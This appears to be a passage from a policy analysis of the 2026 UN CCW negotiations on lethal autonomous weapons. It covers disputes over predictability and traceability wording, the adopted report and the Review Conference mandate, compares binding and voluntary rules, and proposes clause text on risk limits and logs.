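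An unqualified standard of predictability would be impossible to meet, since even a rifle is not perfectly predictable. But "adequately" on its own lets every government decide how much risk of a wrongful attack to accept. If one government accepts a 2 per cent chance per mission and another accepts 10 per cent, then over 500 missions the first can expect about 10 missions with a wrongful attack and the second about 50, and both can say they complied. Australia's proposal was better because it stated a purpose. The system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's effects within the law. A legal reviewer can then at least ask whether a commander had enough information to judge a particular attack.

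Britain also wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". It noted that engineers widely use the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", but that none has a distinct legal meaning. It argued that the second sentence of the clause could use "explainable" alone, because traceability, the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decisions, is close enough to explainability. Dropping "traceable" would have served investigators poorly, because they need a record of what the system did more than an explanation of it.

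Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to help define them. The United States said the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It was open to some of the terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its own wording kept only the testing of "reliability", the word also used in the American lists of principles. The United Arab Emirates accepted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability but noted that the group had no agreed definitions.

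Pakistan gave the best defence of the four terms, predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, by assigning each a separate function. It argued that a commander has to judge an attack by its anticipated effects, which requires a predictable system, and that this judgement means little unless the system is also reliable, meaning that it then behaves consistently. Without traceability and explainability, nobody can investigate an attack afterwards or hold a person accountable for it. Ukraine supported keeping predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible commander would want them. Peru wanted all four, Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability, and Spain called those three cornerstones of compliance with the law.

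According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Utrecht University suggested that if states could not agree on the labels, they could write the substance into other paragraphs. The speaker said much of it was already there. For example, the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated covered predictability. Traceability was the least well covered, so the speaker proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records such as operational logs.

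The next day's draft dropped "explainable" but did not satisfy the objectors. The United Nations reported that Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss, and that a speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions of all four terms. The speaker defined predictability as reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This answers part of Russia's complaint but leaves open who must do the anticipating, so a weapon could meet the definition even if its engineers could predict it but its commander could not.

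### What the adopted report kept

Delegates worked past the Friday 4 September deadline and finished early on Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The text also lost its references to design, development and ethical considerations, and its scope narrowed from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

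The Chair's summary a week later fits this account. He listed a characterisation of autonomous weapons, prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures on accountability, and risk-reduction measures that rest on a single requirement that people "can" understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The summary kept "anticipated effects" and "understood" but dropped the four technical terms.

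The word "can" also weakens the text. The December version said states should ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair changed this on 3 September because understanding is difficult to ensure. The Chair's reason is sound, but a state could meet the new wording by issuing a long manual that no commander has read.

Losing "predictable" probably matters least, because the rule on proportionality already implies it. Losing "traceable" matters more. Under the law of war, states are already expected to investigate suspected violations, but there is much less in that law about keeping records of the software version, sensor data and operator's actions, which an investigator of a drone strike would need. Instead of including the Utrecht sentence on logs, the Chair cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials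 to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so citations should include the wording and the date as well as the paragraph number. The duty to conduct legal reviews, for example, was in paragraph 39 on 2 September and in paragraph 37 two days later.

### Verbs and definitions

In den Bosch, the Chair, told delegates that verbs were something of a headache. "Must" and "shall" suggest a legal duty, while "should" suggests advice, and either can be wrong. The former paragraph 34 said that states "shall" refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Türkiye argued that the law of war governs use, and that states restrict manufacture only through specific treaties, such as the one on chemical weapons. In den Bosch concluded that some delegations would never accept "shall", while "should"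 might weaken duties that states already had. He deleted the paragraph and left the issue for later negotiations. Austria, Germany, New Zealand and others regretted this. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

An introductory phrase, like a verb, can affect whether a measure reads as legally binding. The December text listed testing, training and measures against bias as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group in March to delete those words, because they implied that none of the measures was, or would become, a legal obligation.

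Those who wanted broad coverage did better on the definition. Before the text was adopted without a vote, the Chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected tests based on what a system was designed for or its primary function. This closes a loophole for makers who describe their weapons as remotely operated. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, so it would probably fall within the definition even if Anduril described it that way.

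The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers send a munition against a particular tank column, they have determined the group. If they tell it to attack any tank in a valley, the weapon selects its targets from a category and counts as autonomous. The distinction is clear, but it appears only in a Chair's statement, so a government that dislikes it can argue for a different reading of the text.

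### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and agreed on a mandate early on the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television.

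*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the group's previous mandate was to formulate "elements", so producing an instrument is a step forward, but the same governments can still use the same rule to block the wording they blocked before.

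Several counts of supporters are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 42 | Moving to negotiations on the rolling text, September 2025 |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations on a binding instrument, September 2026 |
| More than 100 | A new international treaty, November 2026 |
| 163 | A UN committee resolution calling for negotiation of "an instrument", October 2026 |

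The first figure is from Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), and the third is from LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian. The 163 are the broadest group because "an instrument" need not be binding. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of the 76 as parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its 128 parties. That would be enough to win a vote, but under consensus one determined opponent can block agreement.

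### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty argue first that it is urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, says that armed forces are already testing and fielding autonomous weapons and that rules should be in place before their use becomes entrenched. It accuses some states of using consensus to block progress and calls negotiations with a deadline the only credible remedy.

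Austria argued that shared rules are needed for clarity. Without them, it said, each government would interpret the law in its own way, and those interpretations could erode the law. Austria also doubted that more discussion would settle anything, since the last week of talks had reopened so many old disputes.

The ICRC wants a binding text that does more than restate existing law. It wants to ban weapons too unpredictable to use lawfully, and also autonomous weapons that target people. One of its reasons is that after a war these weapons could pass to armed groups, criminals or police forces, which may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A text confined to IHL does not cover police use, so the narrower scope adopted in September widens this gap.

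### The case against

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm, that human control matters, and that each state should decide what form that control takes.

The United States raised more technical objections, arguing that several paragraphs misstated the law or exceeded the group's mandate. For instance, it thought the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects duplicated existing prohibitions, and that a paragraph on investigations presented good practice as an obligation. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, did not want the protocol's wording used in a text meant for all states. It said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the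 basis for one. It also argued that the law has not settled which individual is criminally responsible when a machine selects the target.

Nobody at the meeting disputed that existing law applies, but they disagreed over whether general rules are enough. The opponents' case is weaker than it looks. General rules on proportionality require a commander to limit harm, but they do not require a ministry to keep logs or to cap the number of attacks between human checks. Russia's point about reducing harm is a good reason not to ban weapons that spare civilians, such as Wood's imperfect but well-understood drone, but it does not justify leaving their testing unregulated. The Chair answered Türkiye's worry about criminal responsibility by saying that this was exactly why the draft contained words like "traceable", but two days later such words were no longer in the report.

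The American complaint about duplication is stronger. If a new clause repeats an old one in slightly different words, lawyers will look for a reason for the difference, and the older rule may be weakened as a result. Some supporters of a treaty share this fear. Switzerland said it would first check whether any draft preserved existing obligations without qualifying them. A binding protocol that only restated existing rules could therefore do some harm and little good. A protocol would be worth having if it added duties that states do not already accept.

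### What voluntary commitments add

The best-known voluntary text is the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Its ten measures cover all military uses of AI, including decision support. Besides using auditable methods and data, states should test systems appropriately and rigorously within their well-defined uses and throughout their lives, and monitor systems that keep learning. Under the last measure, states should have safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

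These measures are closer to a tester's checklist than anything in the CCW's adopted report. But the declaration has no inspectors and no duty to report, and other endorsers have no right to ask how often the Pentagon waives its own testing requirements. A government can also abandon the declaration without telling anyone, whereas a party leaving the CCW must give a year's written notice. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration.

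The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that about 60 states endorsed, including the United States but not China. The blueprint mentions arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and calls for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China did. Voluntary commitments are supposed to be easier for great powers to accept, so this is a bad sign for voluntary agreements too.

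The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on military AI since December 2024. They affirm that international law applies to military uses of AI beyond weapons, and they let every government contribute its views. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution of December 2025. The Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, so campaigners see it as an alternative to the CCW. Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. Moving to the Assembly would produce a stronger text sooner, as leaving the CCW did for anti-personnel mines. In 1997, a group of governments abandoned the CCW's compromise on mines and wrote a complete ban, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

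| | Binding protocol | Voluntary declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest advantage | Courts, parliaments and armies must treat it as law | States can agree on it quickly and revise it easily |
| Subjects covered so far | Autonomous weapons in attacks | Most military AI, with some attention to escalation |
| Leaving it | Formal notice and a delay | Silence is enough |
| Main weakness in 2026 | Opponents can block it or stay out | Major powers are losing interest |

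A government can press for a protocol in Geneva while publishing how it carries out the declaration's measures. Those reports would also give negotiators some evidence of what works.

### What the CCW text leaves out

The convention limits weapons because of their effects on the people and objects they strike, so its draft rules concern attacks. The rolling text of December 2025 has rules on civilians, target types, duration, area and deactivation. It does not mention escalation, crises, early warning or nuclear forces.

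This leaves out most of the dangers to stability. Suppose two navies' drone swarms, like those Altmann and Sauer imagined, destroy each other by mistake over empty ocean. With no civilians nearby and every target military by nature, the exchange might comply with every targeting rule in the draft and still start a war. Some clauses would help incidentally. For example, the December text mentions a cap on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out alone, which would end the exchange sooner. But the cap is meant to keep effects within IHL, so a navy could reasonably set it very high where no civilians are present.

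Targeting aids are outside the text for a different reason. Its definition covers only systems that include a weapon, and software that recommends targets to an officer has none. If the officer has only seconds for each target, the software may differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon, but the rules on testing, bias and records would not apply to it. Negotiators could extend some of those rules to targeting software without changing the definition, for example by requiring the same logs for any machine recommendation that leads to an attack. Strategic stability is better suited to talks between nuclear-armed rivals than to the CCW.

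### Judging a draft clause

A useful clause specifies who must do what, to what standard, and how they will show that they did it. Clauses drafted by consensus often omit the last of these.

| Clause | Who does what | Standard | Shown how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, December 2025, on stopping a weapon | States ensure that people can deactivate it, or that it can disable itself | "In a timely manner" | Not stated |
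| Rolling text, December 2025, on limiting effects | States restrict targets, time, area and number of engagements | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" | Not stated |
| Political Declaration, on testing | Endorsing states test safety, security and effectiveness | "Appropriate and rigorous" | Not stated |
| CCW mines protocol, 1996, on scattered anti-personnel mines | Parties build mines that destroy or deactivate themselves | At most 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days; at most 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days | Tests can measure it, and parties report each year |

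The first clause would not settle an argument about the air-base gun that keeps firing for 18 seconds after it starts hitting the wrong targets, because its owner could call that timely, as could the owner of a gun that took a minute to stop. States working by consensus under the same convention did agree to exact numbers in the mines protocol. It allows at most 1,000 of every 10,000 scattered mines to remain intact after a month, and at most 10 to still work after four months. Learned software is harder to measure because its failure rate depends on where soldiers use it, so a single limit on failures for all autonomous weapons would make little sense.

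Negotiators could require each state to set and record its own limit on the risk of wrongful attacks. A replacement for paragraph 39(c) might read: "Before a state uses an autonomous weapon, the commander must be able to specify what will trigger an attack, and where and for how long the weapon may attack. The state must set in writing the highest chance of a wrongful attack it will accept in those conditions, hold test results from representative conditions that support this limit, and keep the logs needed to check it afterwards."

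This clause avoids all four disputed words but gives legal reviewers and investigators something to check. A careless government could still write down 10 per cent, but an official would have to sign that figure and might one day have to defend it. Russia would probably call the clause interference in internal affairs, and the United States might prefer "should" to both uses of "must". If supporters have to make one change to win their agreement, they should weaken the verb rather than drop the logs, because a later conference can turn "should" into "must" but nobody can recreate records that a state never kept.
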